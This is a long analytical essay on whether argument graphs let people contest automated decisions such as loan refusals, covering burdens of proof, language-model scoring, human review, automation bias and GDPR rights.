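A victim uses an online form to describe what happened. The software extracts basic facts, such as whether she paid, and asks her to confirm them. It then uses legal rules to check whether it has enough information to determine if this could be fraud, and asks further questions if it doesn't. It can also explain which rules led to a question. At the end it advises her either to continue with her report or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk.

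She can ignore this advice and file her report, and the police process every report regardless of the software's conclusion. She can also correct a fact the software has misread when she is prompted to confirm it. But the entry describes no way for her to dispute the legal rules or get a reasoned answer to an objection.

She may not need one, because the advice isn't binding. For the same reason, it probably isn't the kind of decision Article 22 of the GDPR covers. The main risk is that someone with a good case follows bad advice and gives up, and the police may never learn of the mistake. The entry also doesn't describe a role for the accused seller, who may have more to lose.

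*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) describes another police tool, which affects sellers more directly and helps identify fraudulent webshops. In the paper's example, a shop counts as fraudulent if someone has complained about it, its web address looks suspicious and it isn't on the business register. A complaint stops counting if the customer withdraws it, unless the police already know the owner.

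An honest owner could contest this conclusion quite easily, for instance by proving the shop is on the register. But the example is an altered version of the real system, partly because the real one can't be published, so an owner would have to guess which arguments to attack.

### Have decision subjects tried it?

None of the papers on these systems reports a study in which people contested decisions about them by editing an argument graph. Freedman and colleagues planned to evaluate their method with people, and Dejl and colleagues still listed user studies as possible future work in 2026. The Dutch police asked TNO, a research institute, to study whether people could understand and use their fraud form, and followed its recommendations on language and design. But filling in a form is much easier than finding a faulty argument in a graph and deciding what its score should be.

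Such a study would also have to measure how often people overturn correct decisions. The existing demonstrations in ArgLLMs and ArgEval can't show this because their examples begin with a known mistake. Loan applicants, for instance, have good reason to contest a refusal even when it is correct.

Lee's formula for challenges to language models applies here too. Suppose a system is right 83% of the time, as the best ArgLLMs variant was on medical claims, and that challengers correct 60% of its mistakes. If they also overturn 10% of its correct decisions, its accuracy changes by

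0.17 × 0.6 − 0.83 × 0.1 = 0.019

which is a gain of about two percentage points. If they overturn 15% of the correct decisions, accuracy falls by about two points instead. A useful experiment would therefore give people a mixture of right and wrong decisions without telling them which were which. It would also need someone other than the challenger to decide which edits to accept, as there would be in a bank.

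## Who decides whether a challenge counts?

If the loan applicant could set the scores in the bank's graph herself, she could give her employer's letter a score of 1. This would reduce "employment was not continuous" to 0 and raise the verdict to 0.8. She would get the loan even if she had forged the letter.

If the bank sets the scores, it can truthfully say that it accepted all her arguments and still refuse her. Suppose she submits the letter, a certificate from her course and a statement from a colleague. The bank enters all three as attacks on its objection and gives each a base score of 0.05. Their combined force is about 0.14, which lowers the objection's score from 0.8 to only 0.69 and raises the verdict's score from 0.4 to 0.46.

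Recalculating shows what the verdict would be if the letter had a certain score, but not whether she was really training or how much that should matter to a lender. Someone has to settle both questions before the calculation starts.

### What counts as an answer?

One way to limit the bank's discretion is to make it give a recognised reason for doubting an argument. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued argument schemes, common patterns of reasoning that usually work but can fail. Each scheme comes with critical questions about the ways it can fail.

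The employer's letter fits a scheme that Walton calls argument from position to know. The employer is in a position to know why she took the break and says it was for training, so it probably was. The critical questions are whether the source is in a position to know, whether it is honest, and whether it said this. The bank could ask whether a friendly manager wrote the letter as a favour, or phone the company to check that it sent the letter. But it couldn't score the letter at 0.05 just because its staff don't usually consider letters, which has nothing to do with the three questions.

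The questions identify which doubts are relevant, but not how much each doubt should lower a score. If the manager turns out to be a friend of the applicant, one loan officer might lower the letter's score to 0.4 and another to 0.2. With the bank's objection at 0.8, the letter needs a score above 0.25, so the applicant would get the loan only from the first officer.

It is also unclear who has to answer a challenge. The bank can easily question the employer's honesty. The applicant may then have to prove that her employer is honest, or the bank may have to give a reason for doubting it. Courts deal with this through burdens of proof.

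### Who has to prove what?

*A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) separates three burdens that lawyers often confuse. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and very little is enough. The burden of persuasion determines who loses the point if the judge is still in doubt after hearing all the evidence. The tactical burden falls on whoever would lose if the case ended now, so it can pass back and forth as evidence arrives.

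A bank could use the burden of production to decide what enters the graph. The applicant's letter is some evidence that the break was for training, so the bank would have to admit it and argue about its weight afterwards. If the graph recalculates after every document, it is easy to see which side has the tactical burden. When the verdict is 0.4, the applicant needs to send something more, and if her letter raises it to 0.6, the bank needs to respond.

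*The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) adds the burden of persuasion to a formal system that accepts arguments, rejects them or leaves them undecided. Ordinarily, such a system rejects an argument only if an accepted argument defeats it. If two pieces of evidence contradict each other and neither is stronger, both stay undecided, along with everything that depends on them. With the burden added, the system also rejects an argument that carries the burden if an undecided argument defeats it.

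In one example, a doctor missed a patient's cancer, and it is unclear whether she ordered all the tests the medical guidelines required. The law in the example makes doctors prove that they took proper care. The system never settles whether she followed the guidelines, but it rejects her argument that she was careful, and she has to compensate the patient.

Suppose the applicant's letter says that her break was for training, but the employer's training register has no record of it. If she has to prove that she was training, her argument fails, the bank's objection stands and she is refused the loan. If instead the bank has to prove, on the same evidence, that the break counts against her, its objection fails because she may well have been training. She then gets the loan, unless there is another objection.

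Whoever allocates the burden therefore decides many disputes in advance. In the robo-debt scheme, the Australian government reversed the burden that the law had set. Calegari and colleagues note that the law sometimes departs from the usual allocation because one side is better placed to produce the evidence or because the weaker side needs protection. Both reasons could apply in a dispute with a bank. The applicant can explain her own break, but only the bank has the records to show whether people who take breaks miss more repayments.

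Criminal law often divides the burden of proof between the two sides. A defendant who pleads self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove that it wasn't self-defence. A lender could likewise ask the applicant for some evidence of a good reason for her break, and would then have to show that the break still matters. But a lender is unlikely to do this voluntarily, and as Prakken and Sartor point out, the parties can also dispute who should bear the burden.

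An argument may also rest on a doubtful step. Under an earlier model in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020), the party with the burden must remove doubt about each step as well as the conclusion. If the prosecution's case against self-defence depends on a witness who may be unreliable, the case fails. A bank with the same burden couldn't rely on an employment database whose accuracy was in serious dispute.

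These models use labels, and it isn't obvious how to adapt the models to graphs with scores. Exact ties are rare when every argument has a number, so a rule about who loses a tie would seldom matter. A standard of proof could work as a margin instead. If the bank could refuse a loan only when the attack exceeded the support by more than 0.25, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.375, and the original application, at 0.4, would succeed. But the bank would still have chosen the scores that the margin applies to. Prakken and Sartor doubt that anyone can usually find reliable numbers for evidence, and they think disputes about norms aren't a matter of probability.

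### Letting a language model score the argument

A language model could score the applicant's letter, as one already scores arguments in the claim-checking system of Freedman and colleagues. This would cost little, and the bank could use the same instructions for every applicant.

However, reading the letter isn't enough for a model to verify that the employer wrote it. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, unverified facts that customers sent after a refusal often changed models' decisions. The score might also depend on writing quality, which would favour applicants who write well or paid for a better writing assistant. A bank could test for this by having the model score a clumsy letter and a polished one that state the same facts. Someone could also hide an instruction to the model in the document.

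Vasileiou and colleagues want such systems to show people when an argument rests on speculation, when several models disagree about it, and which conclusions would change if a premise did. If three models scored the letter at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the bank would learn very little from their average, but the disagreement would be a good reason for a person to review the letter.

They also report that larger language models can recognise argument schemes after seeing a few examples, but smaller ones do this poorly. This suggests that the model could do a more modest job, identifying the scheme that the letter fits and listing the critical questions for a person to investigate.

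### Letting a person accept each edit

In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a person and a language model build arguments together from a collection of documents. The system divides arguments into the parts that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished, including the claim, the evidence for it, and the "warrant", the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant. In the loan case, "she took a career break" is evidence and "people who take breaks are more likely to miss repayments" is the warrant. The applicant could admit the break but dispute the warrant.

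In GroundWork, the model's proposed changes have no effect until a person accepts them, while the person's own changes take effect immediately. This protects an analyst from unwanted changes by the model, but GroundWork has no procedure for two people who disagree, because the researchers built it for professionals examining evidence for themselves. A bank could adapt it by requiring a loan officer to accept the applicant's edits too before they take effect. The officer could still accept the letter but give it a score of only 0.05.

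One demonstration of GroundWork shows why accepting arguments one at a time isn't enough. A researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and GroundWork finds sixteen pieces of evidence for and four against. But twelve of the sixteen come from four studies in mice, and the one clinical trial found no additional benefit. The researcher keeps the mouse results but marks them as questionable evidence about patients. Every item is a genuine finding from a real paper, so a reviewer who checked only that would accept them all and reach the wrong conclusion.

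The team also gave hour-long guided demonstrations to four people: a data analyst, a business executive, an attorney and an immunologist. All four distinguished whether an argument supports a claim from how much weight it deserves. The attorney would give a Supreme Court ruling more weight than lower-court decisions supporting the same claim, and the immunologist didn't treat papers without peer review as established evidence. Vink and colleagues conclude that a model should gather details such as a source's date and authority, and let the expert decide how much weight to give the source. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and the study didn't measure whether the system improved anyone's conclusions.

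A loan officer could follow this advice by recording why she chose each score. An applicant can learn almost nothing from a score of 0.2 alone, but if the officer adds "because the letter is unsigned", the applicant knows how to improve her evidence.

Linking each argument to its source text, as Vasileiou and colleagues propose, would also help. It would make invented sources easier to catch and force the bank to produce the record behind "employment was not continuous". But a link proves only that a document contains the statement, which may still be false. Some important premises also have no document to link to. In the cancer example, the argument for the drug depended on results in mice carrying over to people, and none of the papers supporting the drug stated that they do.

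A strict demand for documents would also favour people who keep good records. It would be hardest on people who have to prove that something never happened, as some participants in the Amsterdam study had to.

### False, repeated and overwhelming arguments

Repeating evidence can change a decision even when each item is scored carefully. When the loan officer gives the letter 0.2, the verdict is 0.48 and the bank refuses the loan. Suppose the applicant then sends a letter from her supervisor that repeats the first, and the officer gives it 0.2 as well. DF-QuAD counts the letters as separate evidence with a combined force of 0.36. This lowers the objection to 0.51 and raises the verdict to 0.54, so she gets the loan. Under quadratic energy, she would need a third letter. Someone has to notice that the letters contain only one piece of evidence, and the same check should apply to a bank that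 enters one objection under several names.

Researchers have tried to detect dishonesty from the way people argue. Kontarinis and Toni (2015), in *Identifying Malicious Behavior in Multi-party Bipolar Argumentation Debates*, count two kinds of behaviour as malicious: making an argument one doesn't believe, and withholding a relevant argument that one does. They measure three things about each participant:

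1. Activity, the share of her turns in which she adds something.
2. One-sidedness, which compares her net effect on the result with her total effect. If one argument raises the result by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, she scores 0. If all her arguments push it the same way, she scores 1.
3. How closely her arguments match those of a known group of people.

Kontarinis and Toni expected liars to be unusually active and one-sided and to fit no known group. They expected people who withhold arguments to be one-sided but quiet. They tested this on simulated debates because they knew of no collection of real debates that recorded who had been dishonest. Each debate had twelve participants, of whom three were honest, three could lie, three could withhold arguments, and three could do both. They called the results preliminary but thought the measures might be good indicators of dishonesty.

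They would be poor indicators in a loan dispute. An honest applicant sends in several documents that all support her, and if her circumstances are unusual she resembles no other applicant, so she would look like a liar. A related paper, *Assessing the Impact of Agents in wBAFs*, proposes measuring how much each participant affects the final result, partly to identify misconduct that changes the outcome. This seems more useful, because a bank could first check the documents that changed the verdict. But a large effect isn't evidence of dishonesty, since a genuine letter can change the verdict just as a forged one can.

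The definition of withholding also applies to institutions. If the bank kept quiet about a note in its file confirming the training, it would be behaving maliciously in Kontarinis and Toni's sense. It would be much harder for the applicant to discover the note than for the bank to check her letter.

A participant can also make an argument too complicated to check. In *Malicious Argumentation*, Denzinger considers software agents that argue in formal logic. Before accepting an attack, an agent has to check that it is consistent and contradicts its target. In most useful logics, no method can always complete these checks, so agents stop after a set amount of work and fall back on a default. Accepting by default lets someone win with nonsense that takes too long to refute, while rejecting by default throws out some valid arguments. A reviewer with ten minutes to check four hundred pages of bank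 statements has to choose between the same two defaults.

Limiting how much people can submit can hurt those with good cases. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) treats a dispute as a game. The players take turns adding arguments, and a player loses if she can't produce the outcome she wants on her turn. In one example, a player has the arguments to win but loses because the rules let her add only one at a time. An applicant who faces two objections, each enough for a refusal, would be in the same position if the bank allowed only one document per appeal.

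### When one person's edit changes other people's decisions

In a shared graph such as ArgEval's, an edit prompted by one case also applies to later ones. If the reviewer accepts a false argument, it can therefore cause many wrong decisions. Even a sound edit can harm someone who had no part in the dispute.

For example, a council might use a shared graph to rank applicants for social housing. A family in a crowded flat persuades the council to give overcrowding more weight. That family and others in crowded homes move up the list, but a disabled applicant who lives alone moves down, although nothing about her case has changed. She had no opportunity to argue against the edit.

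GroundWork's design would help here because it keeps the arguments it extracts from documents in a fixed graph. People work in separate graphs that refer to it, so one person's changes don't alter the original or anyone else's analysis. The council could try the family's edit on a copy, run existing cases through the copy, and list everyone whose position would change before deciding whether to adopt the edit. Someone with authority over housing policy should make that decision, because a caseworker may have the power to correct one family's file but not to reorder the whole list.

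### Can the software be the referee?

All these methods leave some judgment to a referee. Diakopoulos argues that the AI system "can't (and shouldn't)" settle these disputes, because they concern norms as well as facts. In his idealised process, the person first argues that the decision should change, and the AI system may then argue that it should stand. Someone then decides between them, and if that were the AI system, it would be judging its own case.

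Diakopoulos thinks it is essential that someone has the power to make the organisation explain itself and accept the result, and he looks to legal, political and media forums for this. A separate AI model unconnected to the original decision might avoid the conflict of interest. But it would have no authority over the bank unless a law or contract granted it, and people could still reasonably object to software deciding which norms should govern them.

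*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also calls for an impartial second look, with defined timelines and remedies tied to public reasons. A loan officer who works for the bank may not be impartial enough. An ombudsman would be better placed to judge impartially, but slower and more expensive.

The applicant may not need to interact with the graph. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), it may be inappropriate for people to interact with the system that made a decision about them, and they need enough information and an effective appeal. She could send an ordinary letter, and a reviewer could work out where it belongs. Applicants would no longer gain an advantage from knowing that a letter helps more as an attack on the objection than as direct support for the loan, but they would depend on the reviewer to place it correctly.

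The law often requires a human reviewer, but appointing one is not enough. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman argued in 2025, as Diakopoulos summarises it, that people who operate a system can contest its outputs only if they have access to the reasons meant to justify them and the authority to act on those reasons. A loan officer who sees only the 0.4 does not have that access. If she can read the whole graph but needs a manager's permission to approve the loan, she still lacks the authority.

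In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022) explain that access matters because people who can't check a system's output for themselves depend on it even when it is wrong. They suggest giving such people two kinds of warning: information that the system is unreliable in this particular case, and independent information that its answer is wrong. For the loan officer, a note that the bank has very few records of people who took breaks for training would be a warning of unreliability. Payslips proving that the applicant never stopped working would show that the answer was wrong.

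Supporters of argument graphs can agree with most of this. In the medical example of Vasileiou and colleagues, the system assembles the evidence and the physician decides how much each piece should count for this patient. A graph could similarly show a loan officer everything the refusal depends on. This is a good reply to the claim that argumentation would replace human judgment, but it leaves open what the applicant should do if she disagrees with the officer. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to define how the two sides resolve disagreements and when the discussion should end.

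### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Human review is worth little if reviewers accept whatever the software recommends. For the 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

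Other research is less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants didn't show this pattern, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had recently made them more alert to discrimination.

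*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined real decisions at an American child abuse hotline, where a technical fault had produced some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, so they didn't depend entirely on the score.

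None of these studies gave the reviewer an objection from the person affected. An objection might make mistakes easier to find, since the reviewer would know where to look, but it might also lead her to overturn correct decisions. If a loan officer using an argument graph can see the verdict change as she moves the slider for the employer's letter, she can choose the score that gives the answer she already wanted. The bank could prevent this by making her score the letter and write down her reasons before she sees the new verdict.

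## Which requirements can an edit to the graph meet, and which can it not?

Editing the graph only recalculates a verdict, however fairly a reviewer scores the applicant's letter. The table lists the ten requirements from the law and the design research, the edit that could help with each, and what people would still have to do.

| Requirement | Edit that helps | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|
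| 1. Notice that software made or shaped the decision | None | The bank has to tell her before she can edit anything |
| 2. Reasons | None, though the graph displays the arguments and scores | Arguments that nobody wrote, and the workings of any separate model behind the graph |
| 3. A chance to state one's view | Add an argument, or attack one | Someone has to read it and score it |
| 4. A human with authority to change the result | None | The bank has to appoint a reviewer and let her overrule the software |
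| 5. An answer | Recalculate the verdict and list the accepted edits | Reasons for rejecting the other edits, from an accountable person, by a deadline |
| 6. A remedy | Reverse the verdict | Compensation, suspension of the decision, and correction of records held elsewhere |
| 7. A usable channel | None | Instructions, plain language and someone to talk to |
| 8. Help from others | None | An independent adviser, and money to pay for one |
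| 9. Access to the norms applied | Remove an attack, or change its weight | The purpose of each rule, and any rule that isn't in the graph |
| 10. A way to challenge the system as a whole | Change a shared argument | Someone entitled to make the change, and a joint route for people with the same complaint |

Editing the graph helps with five of the ten requirements but fully meets none of them. A legal analysis of the GDPR, *Contesting Automated Decisions*, gives a shorter list of what people need to know: the data, the norms behind the inference and the decision, the context and implications, and who is accountable. A graph can represent the data as arguments and many of the norms as attacks and supports. But an attack that shows career breaks count against applicants may not show which manager approved that policy.

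### Four challenges to the loan refusal

Suppose the applicant says her record is wrong and has payslips to prove that the gap in her employment never happened. The bank removes "employment was not continuous" from the graph, the verdict rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and she gets the loan. This is the easiest challenge to meet by editing the graph because nobody has to reconsider a policy.

However, the false gap came from a database, so if the bank corrects only the graph, the gap will return with her next application. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a credit bureau admits a mistake when challenged but doesn't update the record. The bank should correct its own database, and Article 19 of the GDPR generally also requires it to tell anyone it gave the wrong data to.

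The treatment of input errors by Leofante and colleagues suggests that not everyone would call this contestation. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) points out that the GDPR already gives people a separate right to correct their data, which they could use before the decision, so the right to contest must add something. But many people discover a wrong entry only after they have been refused a loan because of it.

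Even a dispute about a record can involve several objections. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed in October 2026 on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions. In its example, an employer rejects an applicant whose record shows four months of relevant experience when the job requires twelve. She could say that the record is wrong, that the employer applied the criterion wrongly, or that four months doesn't show she would do the job badly. In a graph, she would lower the score of "she has too little experience", add an argument that an earlier job should count, or reduce the weight of the attack on hiring her. If the employer told her only that it had considered her "employment information", she wouldn't know which of these edits to try.

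Suppose the loan applicant says, "You ignored a fact." She adds her employer's letter to the graph as an attack on the bank's objection, and the letter, with a score of 0.5, gets her the loan. With a statistical model, she would have to negotiate instead. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model predicts poorly or its prediction for the case is uncertain.

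If the letter scores too low and the software sends her a second refusal without anyone at the bank looking at it, the bank has made another automated decision about her, using new personal data. In Sarra's analysis, one of the exceptions in Article 22 might allow the second decision too, in which case the applicant could contest it and the bank could automate its response again. She could stop the chain by asking for a human. But once a human has decided, the decision is no longer "solely" automated, and the bank might argue that she has lost her right to contest it.

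Sarra's solution is to distinguish a reviewer who changes the result from one who merely confirms it. If the reviewer confirms it, the machine has still determined the outcome, so the person keeps the right to contest it. This reading is sensible, although it isn't explicit in Article 22. Under it, a bank couldn't dispose of appeals by having an employee approve whatever the graph recalculates.

The third challenge is "Your rule is unfair to parents." Suppose the applicant's career break was parental leave. If the bank removes the objection from her graph alone, the next parent gets the same refusal. To help all such parents, the bank could add an argument to the shared graph that applies whenever the break was parental leave and attacks the objection at full strength. This is a single edit, but a loan officer probably has no authority to make it. It would have to come from the committee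 that sets lending policy, or from a regulator or court that can overrule the committee.

She may also struggle to prove that the rule is unfair, because the graph for her case contains nothing about other applicants. According to Stewart, evidence lets people verify their own data, compare their treatment with other people's, and test the system with different inputs. In the United States, the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after its hiring software rejected older applicants. The evidence came from patterns across many applications, which no applicant could have found by editing her own.

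Huang and Grote wouldn't call this third challenge contestation. They put complaints about a whole model under "justification", where the institution and its experts have to show that the model is reliable and fair. To contest a decision in their sense, the decision subject has to find the error in her own case. Separating the two can help her, because she can demand a review of her refusal without proving that the bank mistreats parents in general, and the bank can't dismiss her complaint just because its model treats parents and other applicants equally on average.

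Other researchers set different limits on what counts as contesting a decision. Leofante and colleagues include challenges to the whole model, while Dignum and colleagues would handle those through audits and use appeals for individual decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues leave objections to the lender's ethical standards out of their analysis. What the complaint is called matters less than whether it reaches someone who can change the rule. A bank that adopted the narrow definition could tell the applicant that her objection was outside the scope of the appeal.

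Finally, she might say, "No machine should decide this." The graph has no argument for her to attack. If the bank entered her objection as an attack on "grant the loan", with a score of 0.5, the verdict would fall from 0.4 to 0.35. If it entered the objection as a support, the verdict would rise to 0.5, which is still a refusal. Neither edit represents what she means, because she is objecting to the use of the software and hasn't given a reason for or against the loan.

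A programmer could build a second graph with the topic argument "software may decide loan applications", but it would have no effect unless the bank agreed to stop using the software if that argument lost. Lawyers also don't agree that the right to contest covers such objections. Sarra argues that it doesn't cover a complaint about automation itself, because the right applies where the GDPR already permits automation, but still thinks an organisation must be ready to explain why it chose an opaque system. An article from the University of Melbourne leaves open whether people should be able to contest the use of an algorithm.

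People have won disputes of this kind in other forums. In one case that Pi and colleagues collected, the German state of Hesse defended its police data analysis software, HessenDATA, by citing the state law that authorised it. The Federal Constitutional Court later struck down the relevant provisions.

### When the graph describes another model

In these examples, the graph makes the decision. A bank might instead decide with a statistical model and build a graph afterwards to explain the result. Leofante and colleagues note that their three loan rules could describe a trained classifier that has learned something like "continuous employment". If the applicant adds her letter to such a graph, the graph's output rises to 0.6, but the bank still refuses the loan because she has changed only the explanation, not the model.

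The account may also have been wrong from the start. Leofante and colleagues want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's true reasoning, but a graph can reach the same decisions as the model for different reasons. For example, the model might have learned to give lower scores to people with young children, many of whom have taken career breaks. A graph that attributed the low scores to the breaks would predict most of the model's refusals correctly. If the bank then removed the objection about breaks from the graph, the model would still refuse parents.

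Different challenges need different links between the graph and the model. If the applicant's record is wrong, the bank can correct the data and run the model again. The new run also tests the graph. If the graph predicts an approval and the model still outputs a refusal, the graph probably misdescribes the model.

An ignored fact is harder to account for, because the model has no input for an employer's letter. The bank could adopt a rule that the graph overrides the model once a reviewer has accepted an edit. Otherwise it would have to add an input and retrain the model, which would require past cases that included such letters.

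If the rule is unfair, the bank has to change the model. Leofante and colleagues mention retraining and fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. The bank should then run the new model on past applications from people who took parental leave, to see whether it still refuses them for that reason. It should also check the results for people the edit shouldn't affect, because retraining can change those too.

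The bank could avoid these problems by letting the graph make the decisions, as ArgEval does for brain tumour treatments. Or it could use the graph to justify decisions rather than to describe the model, as in the dialogues that Dignum and colleagues propose. The Contestability comment similarly separates the factors that produced an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. Used this way, the graph would record reasons that bind the bank. If the bank's only reason for refusing the loan were the career break, and the applicant defeated that reason, it would have to lend to her regardless of the model's prediction. This would protect her, but someone would still have to correct the model to stop it making the same mistake about the next applicant.

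### Arguments that nobody wrote

The applicant can attack only the arguments that the bank shows her. Suppose a language model wrote the graph and gave her a harsher score because she has children, but included no argument about her children. She would see "employment was not continuous" scored at 0.8 and could not tell that it would have been 0.5 for an applicant without children.

Huang and Grote discuss a similar problem with explanations, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Many explanations of a refusal can be true at once, so an institution can choose the ones that suit it. Showing people all of them isn't practical either. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a candidate might have got an interview if she were a white man, although changing only her race or only her gender would have made no difference. Five such characteristics, with one alternative for each,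 give 31 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

Their solution is to let people run a limited number of their own queries on the model. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same thing, and Stewart gives a detailed version. Anyone who receives an adverse decision could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application and see the resulting scores. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old called Maria gets a hiring score of 0.42 and needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, in which the employer has to justify the difference.

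This approach could be used alongside graph editing to find faults that editing would miss. The loan applicant could submit her application twice, calling her break "parental leave" the first time and "a sabbatical" the second, and have the software generate a new graph for each. If the objection scored 0.8 for parental leave and 0.5 for the sabbatical, the verdict would be 0.4 for the first and 0.55 for the second, and she would have good evidence of bias. She would need to repeat the test several times, since a language model may score the same argument differently on each run.

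The evidence that such access helps people win is weaker than it looks. Stewart examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers who had evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue, and doesn't claim that access caused the wins. The coding also weakens the evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, so people with stronger cases were more likely to count as having access. The paper also gives two different totals for the cases lost without access, 10 and 12.

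At least one case seems to be in the wrong category. Stewart lists *Twitter v. Taamneh* among the cases where challengers had full access to the algorithm but lost because of Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. The Supreme Court decided the case in 2023 without relying on Section 230, and before the plaintiffs could demand evidence from Twitter.

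### What a new verdict leaves out

Sarra argues that contesting a decision requires a hearing, a chance to present evidence, and an impartial judgment. A graph can help the reviewer draft that judgment by listing the arguments the reviewer accepted and the scores the reviewer gave them. The reviewer still has to explain the scores, because a letter telling the applicant that her score is now 0.46 isn't a reasoned answer. Somebody at the bank also has to take responsibility for the result.

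The graph could also keep a useful record of the review. The Contestability comment asks organisations to record, during the review, what a human reviewer actually considered. A log would show whether the loan officer scored the letter before or after she saw the new verdict, but not how carefully she read the letter.

The comment also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. Argument graphs don't represent this harm because their calculation ignores time. If the applicant wants to buy a house, a corrected verdict is worth much less after the seller has found another buyer. Delay can be more serious in welfare, where a recipient might have lost her home three months after her payments stopped, but the graph would give the same number then as before they stopped. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients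 a hearing before it stops their payments.

Software could at least list what the organisation owes after a successful challenge. Dignum and colleagues suggest attaching obligations to each possible outcome of a dispute. If the applicant won, for instance, the bank might have to approve the loan within five days and refund a fee. They leave the question of how a successful appeal creates such obligations to future work. A court or regulator would still have to enforce them.

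People with the same complaint also cannot act together through the graph. If forty applicants attack the rule about career breaks, each gets her own recalculation and may never learn about the other thirty-nine. The software could count the attacks on each shared argument and alert a manager when the count reached ten. This would help the bank notice the problem, but the applicants would still need a representative and somewhere to bring a joint complaint.

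Schmude and colleagues discussed a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud with their 14 experts. The experts distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and court proceedings from other routes. There was also concern that agencies might receive too many requests. Joint complaints could reduce that burden, since an agency could consider a disputed rule once instead of answering the same objection repeatedly.

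### Is a partial mechanism worth having?

A supporter of argument graphs could reply that laws and managers have to fill most of these gaps, for example by providing compensation or an ombudsman, whatever software the bank uses. On this view, the graph is worth having if it improves the parts of an appeal that it does affect.

The graph could plausibly make appeals faster. Suppose the applicant sends the loan officer a long complaint and a dozen documents. The officer can see from the graph that the refusal depends on the career break, that the employer's letter answers this objection, and that any score above 0.25 would reverse the verdict. She can then spend her time checking whether the letter is genuine instead of working out what is relevant.

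The bank's reasons would also be easier to check. An auditor could retrieve every employer's letter that the bank scored last year and ask why some got 0.2 and others 0.6. In an ordinary appeals file, the auditor would have to infer from the officers' notes how much each letter counted. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one government decision can reveal systemic errors and save money in the long run. A shared graph could make such a discovery more useful, because the bank could correct the argument, rerun old cases and contact the people it should have approved.

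This is a good reply, although nobody seems to have measured whether argument graphs speed up appeals. Staff would have to maintain the graph and put each new objection in the right place, which could use up much of the time saved.

The greater risk is that an organisation will treat the partial mechanism as a complete one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work to warn that organisations can gain deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. A bank that lets applicants edit a graph online should at least include a box for objections that don't fit the graph, and send those objections to someone who can change its lending policy.
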